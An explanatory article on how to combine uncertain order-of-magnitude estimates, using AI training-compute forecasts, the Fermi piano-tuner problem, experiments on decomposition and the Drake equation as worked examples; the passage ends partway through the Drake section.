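# Combining order-of-magnitude compute estimates in AI forecasting

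## Orders of magnitude and the operations that combine estimates

Many forecasts of advanced AI start from compute, the amount of arithmetic that computers do to train a model. A forecaster estimates how much compute a given kind of AI would take and how quickly developers can get more, then works out the year in which they will have enough. Estimates of the requirement commonly have error bars of a factor of a thousand or more, and estimates from different methods can differ by even more, so forecasters collect several and combine them. They may multiply them, add them, pick the smallest, or average them in one of several ways. These operations are suited to different questions, and with estimates this uncertain, choosing the wrong one can change the result by a factor of a million.

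The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for decimals. *Estimation*, a guide that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI wrote for its database of AI models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, while some papers count it as one. People often use the word "compute" both for a total number of FLOP and for a rate, which is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) separates the two because some new algorithms take very few operations in total to develop but need a lot of hardware running at once. A rate has to be multiplied by a time, which gives a number of FLOP, before it can be added to another number of FLOP.

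The quantities are large enough to need shorthand, in which 1e24 means 1 followed by 24 zeros. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. It also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra took more, at nearly 1e27 calculations, compared with 1.8e19 for GPT-1 in 2018, according to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

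Forecasts of future requirements range far more widely than that. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors forecast used quantities of computation in nature, such as that of a human brain over a lifetime, to guess the compute needed to train transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did). In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra said the answer spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Compute growing fivefold a year would take more than thirty years to cross that range.

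### Orders of magnitude and log space

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Two numbers that differ by 3 OOM differ by a factor of 1,000. The growth from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra is a factor of about fifty million, or 7.7 OOM. Subtracting base-10 logarithms is a quick way to find this, since the logarithm of 1e27 is 27, that of 1.8e19 is 19.3, and the difference is 7.7.

That subtraction is an example of working in log space, which means replacing each quantity with its logarithm. Ratios become differences, and multiplication becomes addition. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 chips, each doing 1e14 FLOP/s, runs for 1e6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The exponents 3, 14 and 6 add up to 23, so the cluster does 1e23 FLOP. Adding quantities has no equally simple equivalent in log space. For example, the sum of 1e24 and 1e30 is 1.000001e30, whose logarithm is 30.0000004.

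Rough estimates suit log space because their errors tend to be multiplicative. An estimate of 1e26 FLOP that could be off by a factor of 100 either way covers a range from 1e24 to 1e28. On a linear scale, the upper end of that range is 100 times as far from 1e26 as the lower end. In log space, both ends are 2 OOM away.

Averages also differ between the two scales. The arithmetic mean of 1e24 and 1e30 is about 5e29, half the larger number. The geometric mean, which is the average in log space, is 1e27, whose exponent is halfway between the other two. Neither is the correct average in general, and both are poor summaries for some questions discussed later in this section.

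### The lognormal and log-uniform distributions

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed. Forecasters often use the lognormal, partly because it cannot go below zero and partly because the product of many independent positive factors tends towards it. This happens because the factors' logarithms add, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution. The distribution is determined by μ and σ, the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithm. People who think in factors of ten usually give the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm instead, which is a spread in OOM. Multiplying that spread by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, gives σ.

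The median, the value that the true figure has an even chance of exceeding, is exp(μ). The mean, the average over all possible values weighted by their probability, is larger. To find it, write y for the natural logarithm of the quantity, multiply exp(y) by the bell curve in y, and integrate. The exponent inside the integral is y − (y − μ)²/2σ², and completing the square turns it into

μ + σ²/2 − (y − μ − σ²)²/2σ².

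The last term describes another bell curve, with the same width and its centre moved up by σ², and a bell curve integrates to 1. What remains is exp(μ + σ²/2), so

mean / median = exp(σ²/2).

The two are nearly equal when σ is small, but they differ greatly at the spreads typical of AI forecasts.

| Spread | Mean divided by median | Chance that the true value exceeds the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOM | 1.9 | 28% |
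| 1 OOM | 14 | 12% |
| 2 OOM | 40,000 | 1% |
| 3 OOM | 23 billion | 0.03% |

The shifted bell curve in the derivation also shows where the mean's excess over the median comes from. With a spread of 1 OOM, half of the mean comes from values more than 200 times the median, which have a combined probability of only about 1%. With a spread of 2 OOM, the true value will almost certainly be lower than the "expected compute" an estimator reports. The mean is still the right figure for some purposes, such as an expected bill, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means, whatever the distributions. The median is the better guide to questions such as "is this much compute probably enough?" It is easy to forget to convert the spread to natural logarithms. Putting σ = 1 into the formula for a spread of 1 OOM gives a ratio of mean to median of 1.65 instead of 14.

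A spread of 1 OOM puts about two thirds of the probability within a factor of 10 of the median, and 90% within a factor of 44. Epoch AI grades its estimates for existing models by their 90% ranges: a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". If the errors are lognormal, these ranges correspond to spreads of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 OOM. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, is graded "Speculative". A spread of 1 OOM is therefore slightly wider than that of careful estimates for an existing model whose developer has not disclosed the details, and it is optimistic for a model that nobody has built.

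An estimator who has bounds but no best guess can use a log-uniform distribution, which gives each order of magnitude in the range the same probability. A range from 1e24 to 1e30 spans six orders of magnitude, so each gets a probability of one sixth. The median is the geometric mean of the bounds, 1e27. The mean is the difference between the bounds divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio, which is 7.2e28, about 72 times the median. An ordinary uniform distribution over the same range puts 90% of the probability between 1e29 and 1e30, so it is not neutral about the order of magnitude.

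### Five operations on the same two numbers

The table combines two estimates, a low one of 1e24 FLOP and a high one of 1e30 FLOP, each lognormal with a spread of 1 OOM. The right operation depends on what each one estimates, so the table pairs each operation with a question for checking whether it applies. The maximum has its own row as the counterpart of the minimum. The last column gives the probability, under each operation, that a training run of 1e28 FLOP would cover the requirement.

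| Operation | Test question | Result | Spread | Chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | Would doubling one input, with the others unchanged, double the answer? | 1e54 FLOP squared, which has no meaning | none | none |
| Add | Does the project have to pay for every item separately? | 1e30 FLOP | 1 OOM | 2% |
| Minimum | Would any one of these routes do on its own? | 1e24 FLOP | 1 OOM | over 99.9% |
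| Maximum | Must the same compute clear every one of these bars? | 1e30 FLOP | 1 OOM | 2% |
| Mix | Is exactly one of these accounts right, and is it unclear which? | Two peaks, at 1e24 and 1e30 FLOP | 3.2 OOM | 51% |
| Update | Are these independent measurements of one number? | 1e27 FLOP | 0.7 OOM | 92% |

A training run of 1e28 FLOP would use about ten times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's, and at fivefold growth a year developers would reach it in roughly a year and a half. Depending on the operation used to combine them, the same two estimates imply that the requirement is almost certainly below 1e28 FLOP, almost certainly above it, or about equally likely to be either. A forecaster who chooses the operation by habit therefore assumes one of these answers without arguing for it.

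Multiplication is for the factors of one quantity. The number of chips, the speed of each chip and the running time are factors of training compute, because doubling any of them doubles the total and setting any of them to zero brings it to zero. Units give a quick check. Chips times FLOP/s per chip times seconds comes out in FLOP, as it should, whereas the low estimate times the high one comes out in FLOP squared. Two rival totals can never be factors of each other. (The errors of the factors combine in log space too, and the old exercise of guessing the number of piano tuners in a city is the usual way to learn how.)

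Estimates are added when they measure parts of a whole. If a project has to run 1e30 FLOP of experiments before a final training run of 1e24 FLOP, the total is about 1e30, and the final run is a millionth of it. The high estimate is the dominant term, meaning it is so much larger than the rest that it nearly equals the sum. Raising the low estimate by a factor of 1,000 would increase the total by only a tenth of a percent, so the low estimate's uncertainty barely matters, and the sum has nearly the same 1 OOM spread as the high estimate. (The spread is harder to work out when several uncertain items are of similar size, a familiar problem in project budgets.) Real estimates often combine addition and multiplication. When Epoch AI counts operations from a model's design, it adds up the FLOP of the network's layers for one pass over a piece of data, then multiplies that sum by the amount of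 data and by three to account for the backward passes of training.

Taking the minimum is right when each estimate is for a different method of achieving the same result and any one method would suffice. If one method of building a system takes 1e24 FLOP and another takes 1e30, the system takes 1e24, because a developer who knows about both will use the one that takes less compute. The higher estimate doesn't affect the answer, even if it is accurate. This holds only if someone would actually use the method that takes less compute, since a method that no laboratory is pursuing does not reduce the compute anyone uses.

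When any of several routes would suffice, the compute requirement is the minimum across them, and uncertainty about each route lowers that minimum further. The effect is negligible when the routes are 6 OOM apart, but it matters when they are close. Suppose two independent routes each have a lognormal estimate with a median of 1e24 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1 OOM. The smaller of the two requirements has a median of about 2.9e23 FLOP, because either route could turn out low. With five such routes the median falls to about 7e22 FLOP, a factor of 13 below that of a single route. A forecaster who estimates only the most familiar route will therefore tend to overestimate the requirement, even if the estimate for that route is fair.

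One argument in the dispute over Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s, took the earlier of two possible arrival dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if deep learning, the current method, would pay off only in the 2050s, people working hard on alternatives would probably find a new paradigm sooner. The retrospective concludes that this reasoning was basically right, although the faster-than-forecast progress came from the existing method and no new paradigm has appeared.

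When every condition is necessary, the combined estimate is the maximum rather than the minimum. For example, if a single training run must be large enough for a model to learn both language, at 1e24 FLOP, and long-range planning, at 1e30 FLOP, then it needs 1e30 FLOP. If the two abilities required separate runs, the total would be the sum, which is at most twice the larger estimate, or 0.3 OOM above it. Confusing a sum with a maximum therefore rarely matters, but confusing either with a minimum would give an error of 6 OOM in this example.

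### Mixing rival accounts and updating on measurements

The two remaining operations apply when both estimates are of the same number. This is the usual situation in forecasting, and the one where it is easiest to choose the wrong operation.

Mixing combines estimates from rival accounts when exactly one of them is right. If one theory of learning implies a requirement near 1e24 FLOP, another implies 1e30, and a forecaster finds them equally plausible, each draw from the mixture starts with a coin toss. Heads means drawing from the low distribution, and tails means drawing from the high one. This averages the probabilities that the two distributions assign to each value. It is easy to confuse with averaging the values themselves, which would give a single hump around 5e29 FLOP, a figure that neither theory implies.

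The variance of an even mixture is the variance inside each account plus the square of each account's distance from the centre. In OOM, this is 1 + 3² = 10, which gives a spread of about 3.2. The curve has a peak at each estimate and a deep valley between them. Its median is 1e27, the geometric mean of the estimates, but the true value has only a 2.3% chance of being within a factor of ten of that. Its arithmetic mean is about 7e30, above both estimates, because the upper tail of the high account dominates it. The true value is therefore probably not close to either the median or the mean, so it is better to report a mixture's peaks and their weights than a single number.

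Those weights also largely determine the probabilities a forecaster wants. The table gives a 51% chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough, and almost all of that comes from the 50% weight on the low account. Raising that weight to 90% would raise the chance to 90%. Refining the estimates within each account, for example by halving their spreads, would barely change the 51%.

Updating suits independent measurements of a single number, such as those two teams make with different noisy instruments. It weights each measurement in proportion to the reciprocal of its variance, and the variance of the result is 1 divided by the sum of those reciprocals. In the example both variances are 1, so the result lies halfway between the exponents, at 27, with a variance of one half and a spread of 0.7 OOM. Updating is attractive because the combined estimate is narrower than either measurement alone, and this narrowing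 is legitimate when independent errors partly cancel.

Here, though, the method fails badly because the combined spread depends only on the two variances, not on the 6 OOM gap between the readings. Two teams that both measured exactly 1e27 would also end up with 0.7 OOM. Yet the disagreement is strong evidence that the assumptions about the instruments are wrong. If both spreads were 1 OOM and the errors were independent, the difference between the readings would have a standard deviation of 1.4 OOM, and a gap of 6 OOM or more would occur about once in 45,000 cases.

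Suppose a forecaster initially gave a 1% chance that one of the two methods was worthless, meaning its estimate could have landed anywhere in a 20 OOM range. A gap this large is about 1,400 times more likely if one method is worthless than if both are sound, so after seeing the estimates, the forecaster should raise that 1% to about 94%. The estimates don't show which method is worthless, so about 47% goes to the low estimate alone, 47% to the high estimate alone, and only 6% to the combined estimate of 1e27. This is very close to the even mixture.

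It is therefore worth comparing the gap between the estimates with their stated spreads before merging them. Had the two estimates been 1e26 and 1e27, a gap of 1 OOM would have been unremarkable, and the merged estimate of about 3e26 FLOP with a spread of 0.7 OOM would have been sound, provided that the errors were independent. Two methods that share an input, or that come from people with the same preconceptions, can agree closely and both be wrong.

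Philosophers and statisticians study the same choice as opinion pooling, where mixing is "linear" pooling and updating corresponds to "multiplicative" pooling. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) make the use of the multiplicative rule depend on whether the people giving opinions hold private information or share the same information. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) is a more recent survey of the rules.

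## Counting piano tuners by multiplying rough factors

A Fermi problem asks for a quantity that nobody in the room can look up, and the solver reaches it by multiplying factors that are easier to guess. The name comes from the physicist Enrico Fermi. According to the University of Houston's *Back of an Envelope*, he asked his students at the University of Chicago how many piano tuners worked in the city and expected them to answer from what they already knew. Every factor in the problem passes the doubling test for multiplication, since twice as many pianos would need twice as many tuners:

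tuners = people × pianos per person × tunings per piano per year × hours per tuning ÷ hours a tuner works per year.

Multiplying the first four terms gives the hours of tuning the city needs in a year. Dividing that by the hours of tuning one tuner does in a year gives the number of tuners.

*Superforecasting*, in an excerpt published by Outlook Business, starts with a population of 2.5 million and a guess of one piano for every fifty people, counting schools and bars as well as homes, which gives 50,000 pianos. One two-hour tuning each per year takes 100,000 hours. A tuner who works 2,000 hours a year but spends a fifth of them travelling has 1,600 left for tuning, so the city needs about 63 tuners. An older classroom solution, given on the Australian mathematics teachers' association (AAMT) page *Piano Tuners*, starts with 3 million people in families of four. If one family in five has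 a piano, there are 150,000 pianos. At four tunings per working day, or about 1,000 a year, the city needs 150 tuners. The classroom answer is 2.4 times the book's because it assumes three times as many pianos but about 1,000 tunings a year per tuner instead of 800.

### A range for each factor

Giving each factor a range shows how much the answer could vary. In the table below, the population range comes from *Superforecasting*, whose narrator is 90% sure of it. The piano range runs from one per hundred people, the book's guess for private owners alone, to one per twenty, the classroom figure. The other ranges are guesses, also meant to hold with 90% probability. The hours per tuning include travel.

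| Factor | Low | High | Geometric mean | Uncertainty either way | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 million | 3.5 million | 2.3 million | 1.5× | 8% |
| Pianos per person | 1/100 | 1/20 | 1/45 | 2.2× | 30% |
| Tunings per piano per year | 0.25 | 2 | 0.71 | 2.8× | 50% |
| Hours per tuning | 1.5 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4× | 6% |
| Hours worked per tuner per year | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,410 | 1.4× | 6% |

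The central values give 54 tuners. Setting every factor to the end of its range that lowers the answer gives 3 tuners, and setting every factor to the opposite end gives 1,050. That range is far too wide, because if the factors are independent, the chance that all five lie beyond the ends that raise the answer is about one in three million. The 90% range for the product is a factor of 4.3 either way, or about 13 to 235 tuners.

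No exact count exists to check this estimate against. The psychologist Daniel Levitin found 83 listings for piano tuners in the Chicago Yellow Pages, but many were duplicates. A reader commenting on Joyce's *How Many Piano Tuners Are There in Chicago?* (2010), a Wolfram Alpha blog post, cited a 2009 count of 58 registered piano technicians in two local chapters of their professional guild. Registration requires exams and annual dues, so the reader took 58 as a lower bound. The reader also doubted that unregistered tuners outnumbered registered ones by more than three to one, which would put the total at about 230 at most.

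Official statistics provide only a rough check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists 350 jobs in metropolitan Chicago, but that figure covers repairers and tuners of all instruments, includes an area much larger than the city, and excludes the self-employed. Nationally, two thirds of these jobs are in a retail category that includes instrument shops. The figure for May 2025, given in Wagedex's *Musical Instrument Repairers and Tuners in Chicago-Naperville-Elgin*, is 150. The drop of more than half in two years probably reflects survey noise, because the occupation is so small. Together, the counts suggest between 60 and 230 tuners, so all three estimates are right to within a factor of about four. *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem*, a US government teaching page, gives a slightly smaller likely error, a factor of 2 or 3.

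### Why the errors partly cancel

Write e for the error of one factor in log space, meaning the logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value. An overestimate has a positive e and an underestimate a negative one. Because multiplication becomes addition in log space, the error of the product is the sum of the e's, with the sign flipped for any factor that divides. Squaring that sum gives the squares of the individual errors plus cross terms such as 2e₁e₂. If the errors are independent and have no systematic direction, each cross term is positive as often as negative and averages zero. Only the squares remain, so

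σ(product) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²).

If five independent factors are each uncertain by a factor of 2 (a standard deviation of 0.30 OOM), their product has a standard deviation of √5 × 0.30 = 0.67 OOM, or a factor of 4.7. Multiplying the five 2s together gives 32, which overstates the uncertainty.

Treating each error as a coin toss shows the same thing without logarithms. Suppose each of the five factors is equally likely to be double or half its true value. In 20 of the 32 possible combinations, three errors go one way and two go the other, so the product is off by a factor of 2. In ten, it is off by a factor of 8. In the other two, where the errors are all high or all low, it is off by a factor of 32.

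If the errors are fully correlated, those two combinations are the only possible ones, and 32 is the right figure. Real cases usually fall in between. When n factors have the same spread σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the product's spread is σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ). For the five factors, a correlation of 0.25 raises the uncertainty from a factor of 4.7 to a factor of 9, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 15. Such correlations arise easily. For example, an estimator with well-off, musical friends will probably overestimate both how many people own pianos and how often they have them tuned. If the calculation divides by one of the two correlated factors, the correlation reduces the uncertainty instead, because errors in the same direction cancel.

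Squaring makes large uncertainties count for much more than small ones. Half the variance in the piano estimate comes from the tuning frequency. Looking up Chicago's exact population would narrow the final uncertainty only from a factor of 4.3 to 4.1, whereas learning how often people tune their pianos would narrow it to 2.8. (In the Drake equation, a similar product for the number of civilisations in the galaxy, one factor is so uncertain that the others hardly matter.)

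Raising a factor to a power is like multiplying several fully correlated factors. The logarithm of xᵏ is k times the logarithm of x, so its error is k times as large. Taking a square root therefore halves the log error, and someone who overestimates the radius of a ball by a factor of 2 overestimates its volume by a factor of 8. Two independent factors that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 have a product uncertain by a factor of 2.7, but the uncertainty is a factor of 4 if the same factor enters twice, as it does in one of the AI forecasts built on biological anchors.

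### The geometric mean of two bounds

The central values in the table are geometric means of the bounds. If the true value is as likely to be some factor above the guess as the same factor below it, the guess should lie halfway between the bounds on a log scale. The geometric mean also minimizes the largest factor by which the guess can be wrong. For a range from 0.25 to 2 tunings a year, a guess of 0.71 can be wrong by at most a factor of 2.8. The arithmetic midpoint, 1.125, would be wrong by a factor of 4.5 if the true value were at the lower bound.

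For a narrow range, it hardly matters whether one uses the arithmetic midpoint or the geometric mean. *Superforecasting* uses the arithmetic midpoint for Chicago's population and gets 2.5 million, while the geometric mean would give 2.3 million. The actual figure is about 2.7 million, so the midpoint happens to be closer here. The differences accumulate over several wide ranges, though, and arithmetic midpoints for all five factors would give 127 tuners instead of 54.

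The geometric mean is only as reliable as its bounds. An estimator who cautiously lowers the lower bound on pianos per person from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand also lowers the central guess tenfold, probably without meaning to. A lower bound of zero makes the geometric mean zero. For shares and probabilities close to 1, the geometric mean can give contradictory answers. If between 50% and 98% of pianos are in private homes, the geometric mean is 70%. Equivalently, 2% to 50% are elsewhere, but the geometric mean of that range is 10%, which implies 90% in homes. Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids the contradiction, since 1 to 1 and 49 to 1 give 7 to 1, or 87.5%, and the complement gives the same answer. The geometric mean is also a median, so it is too low for anyone who needs an expected total.

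### Experiments on breaking questions into factors

The square-root rule describes how errors combine, but it doesn't show that people guess the factors well enough for the method to work. Psychologists call the method decomposition and have usually tested it by giving some people the whole question and others a ready-made list of factors. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon reported an early test in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), with questions such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. They concluded that decomposition typically improves accuracy and seldom harms it. Donald MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic also found that it improved accuracy, in a 1988 study of sixteen similar problems.

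*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed both data sets and found that the benefit of decomposition depended on the question. It measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value or the reverse, whichever is at least 1. For six problems from 1988 with very large answers and wide disagreement, direct estimates were off by a factor of 99 and decomposed ones by a factor of 3. For five problems with smaller answers and more agreement, such as the numbers of physicians and marriages, decomposition raised the error ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. These figures come from group averages, in which individual errors cancel, and MacGregor and Armstrong chose the dividing lines after seeing the data.

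They therefore ran a new experiment with 280 people recruited through advertisements in the University of Oregon's newspaper. They randomly assigned participants to direct or decomposed versions of ten problems, and 30 to 65 people answered each version. The table gives the geometric mean of the individual error ratios.

| Quantity | True value | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
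| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
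| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition helped for five of the six large quantities, although the gains for shoes and trousers were too small to distinguish from chance. The paper describes the overall gain as "approximately a 20-fold improvement", but this is the median difference between error ratios, and subtracting ratios exaggerates the gain. Dividing each direct error by the decomposed one and averaging in log space gives a 4.7-fold improvement for the six large quantities. Decomposition roughly doubled the error for the four small ones. After the reanalysis, MacGregor and Armstrong also changed their definition of a large number from more than seven digits to at least seven, which added the area of the US, one of the most successful cases. Without it, the average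 improvement is still about 3.5-fold.

The method failed on the question about Argentine immigrants because people disagreed as much about each part as about the answer itself, so multiplying the parts could only add uncertainty. The interquartile range of the estimates grew from 1.0 to 2.1 OOM. An increase of that size would take four or five independent parts, or two whose errors moved together, and MacGregor and Armstrong report that the errors were not independent. One of the parts was the population of the United States, which any forecaster could have looked up, but the median guess was wrong by a factor of two.

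Decomposition also did not produce more estimates within 10% of the truth. Across all ten problems, 10.9% of direct estimates and 9.0% of decomposed ones were that close, while participants had expected 39% and 33%. Decomposition helped people avoid errors of one or two orders of magnitude.

Newer experiments in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) looked at groups. In the first study, 125 groups of four discussed estimation questions in online chatrooms, and raters scored how much each conversation relied on breaking the problem up. Higher scores went with lower error, but the correlation was only −0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The second study, with 240 people, is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the method. Groups told to decompose the problem did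 better than groups told to combine their initial guesses. In a third study, with 160 people, decomposition helped groups working together more than individuals working alone.

Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, had 285 people estimate facts about animals twice. Before the second attempt, some of them estimated the same fact for two similar animals. Averaging the two attempts tended to help, and the similar-animal method beat the alternatives on some measures. But the method did not significantly change how often the average was closer to the truth than the first guess. It also compares similar animals instead of multiplying factors, so the study provides little evidence about multiplication.

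### Extra factors and shared bias

Critics of long chains of factors object that every factor adds its own error, so a longer calculation can look more careful while being less accurate. The square-root rule partly supports them. If "pianos per person" is uncertain by a factor of 2.2, splitting it into two independent factors improves the estimate only if each is uncertain by a factor of less than about 1.8, and otherwise makes it worse.

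Shared bias is more serious than independent error because it grows with the number of factors rather than with its square root. Ten factors that are each 20% too high make the product 6.2 times too high, whereas ten independent errors of about 20% would typically leave it off by a factor of 1.8. In the review chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor identifies multiplicative decomposition as especially sensitive to correlated errors. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) found that people could be trained to build their own breakdowns, but that misinformation in a breakdown could seriously bias the result.

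A product of factors should be compared with a direct guess, which has its own errors and biases. Multiplying five independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of 2, is worse than a direct guess that is usually right to within a factor of 1.2, as with the number of presidents, but much better than one that is typically off by a factor of 93. Writing the factors down also lets a critic find the doubtful one and replace it with data. A second breakdown that shares no inputs with the first can expose a bias. For the piano tuners, multiplying the 58 registered technicians by 1 to 4 to account for the unregistered gives a central estimate of 116. This differs from the 54 in the table by a factor of 2.1, well within the uncertainty factor of 4.3, so the comparison gives no sign of a large shared bias.

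The objection is stronger for chains of probabilities, in which a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of all the steps an event requires. No probability exceeds 1, so adding a step can only lower the result or leave it unchanged, and several critics, including Yudkowsky, argue that the method consistently produces estimates that are too low. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports two experiments that support breaking probabilities into parts. Business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, and probabilities calculated from conditional parts were more reliable and more accurate than direct estimates, apparently because combining the parts reduced random error and overly extreme judgements.

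The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024) tested the objection on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, using 100 forecasting questions that resolved after its training data ended. Multiplying conditional probabilities gave a logarithmic score of −0.206, compared with −0.439 for direct answers (closer to zero is better). niplav had expected the direct answers to score better. The prompt for direct answers didn't allow written reasoning, so the gain may have come from longer reasoning rather than from multiplying. niplav suggested also testing a prompt that simply tells the model to think step by step, which would help separate the two explanations.

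## The Drake equation and a factor that is almost unknown

No factor in the piano tuner estimate was uncertain by more than a factor of three. The Drake equation is a similar product, but one of its factors is uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude. It estimates N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that others could detect:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

R is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the average number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life begins on a fraction f_l of the habitable planets, intelligence evolves on a fraction f_i of the planets with life, and a fraction f_c of the intelligent civilisations become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. The astronomer Frank Drake came up with the equation while planning a 1961 meeting at Green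 Bank, the first conference on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, according to *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025).

Multiplying the factors is correct because each fraction applies only to what remains after the earlier ones. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes the equation as a long chain of nested subsets. The product of the first six factors is the number of new detectable civilisations per year. If one appears every century and each lasts 10,000 years, about 100 exist at any time.

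Most users of the Drake equation have put in a single best guess for each factor. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) collected dozens of the resulting estimates of N, which run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Because 64% of them are above 100, it is puzzling that astronomers have detected no other civilization. Fermi raised the question with colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, and it became known as the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the paradox comes from using best guesses.

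### Nine factors between 0 and 0.2

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with an invented example. The probability that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, and each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the best guess for the product is one in a billion. The expected number of civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars is then 100. If civilisations arise independently and the expected number is N, the chance of having none is e^−N. For N = 100 that is 3.7e-44, so an empty galaxy looks almost impossible.

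By contrast, a simulation that repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range and multiplies the draws gives an empty galaxy 21.45% of the time.

The simulated galaxies also have 100 civilisations on average, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. The error comes from putting that average into e^−N. About 2% of draws have N above 1,000, and these pull up the mean, while the median is only about 9. Since e^−N is almost zero for any N above 10, the chance of an empty galaxy depends on how often N is small, and N is below 1 in about a quarter of the draws. Small shortfalls are enough to bring N this low, since N would be 1 if every factor were 0.06 instead of 0.1.

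The uncertainty in this example is small compared with that in the real Drake equation. Each factor has a spread of 0.43 OOM, so by the square-root rule the product has a spread of 1.3 OOM. Ignoring that spread changed the probability of an empty galaxy by more than 42 OOM.

### The two full analyses

Sandberg and colleagues then applied the method to the real equation in two ways. In one, they gathered the published guesses for each factor, drew one guess per factor at random, multiplied the seven draws and repeated the process. In the other, they based their own probability distribution for each factor on the scientific literature.

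| Result for N | Resampled published guesses | Their own distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that N is below 1 | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that N is below 1e-10 | 10% | 38% |

N is an expected number of civilisations, so it can be a fraction. The paper takes an N below 1 to mean humanity is alone in the galaxy, which closely approximates averaging e^−N. An N below 1e-10 means humanity is probably alone in the observable universe, which has tens of billions of times as many stars as the Milky Way.

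The resampled guesses summarize published opinion, which is probably overconfident. Even so, their distribution has a low tail more than 30 orders of magnitude long, because a few researchers have proposed very small values for some factors. The 30% figure is also uncertain, with a bootstrap confidence interval of 27% to 52%.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's own distributions are log-uniform for every factor except f_l. The standard deviation of a log-uniform distribution is its width in OOM divided by √12, so the lifespan L, which covers 8 OOM, has a standard deviation of 2.3 OOM. The last two columns below are calculated from the distributions.

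| Factor | Distribution | Spread | Share of the variance of log N |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, stars formed per year | Log-uniform, 1 to 100 | 0.6 OOM | 0.04% |
| f_p, stars with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.3 OOM | 0.01% |
| n_e, habitable planets per system | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.3 OOM | 0.01% |
| f_l, habitable planets with life | 1 − e^−r, where r is lognormal with median 1 and spread 50 OOM | 29 OOM | 99.2% |
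| f_i, living planets with intelligence | Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | 0.9 OOM | 0.09% |
| f_c, detectable civilisations | Log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 | 0.6 OOM | 0.04% |
| L, years detectable | Log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion | 2.3 OOM | 0.6% |

### Why the start of life decides the result

In the formula for f_l, r is the expected number of times that life would start on one habitable planet. It is the product of a rate per unit of volume and time, the volume of suitable material, and the time available. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the time is uncertain by about 3 OOM, since life might need a rare geological period to start or might be able to start at any point in billions of years. The volume is uncertain by at least 20 OOM, because the chemistry might work throughout an ocean or only in thin, heated films with unusual concentrations of ingredients.

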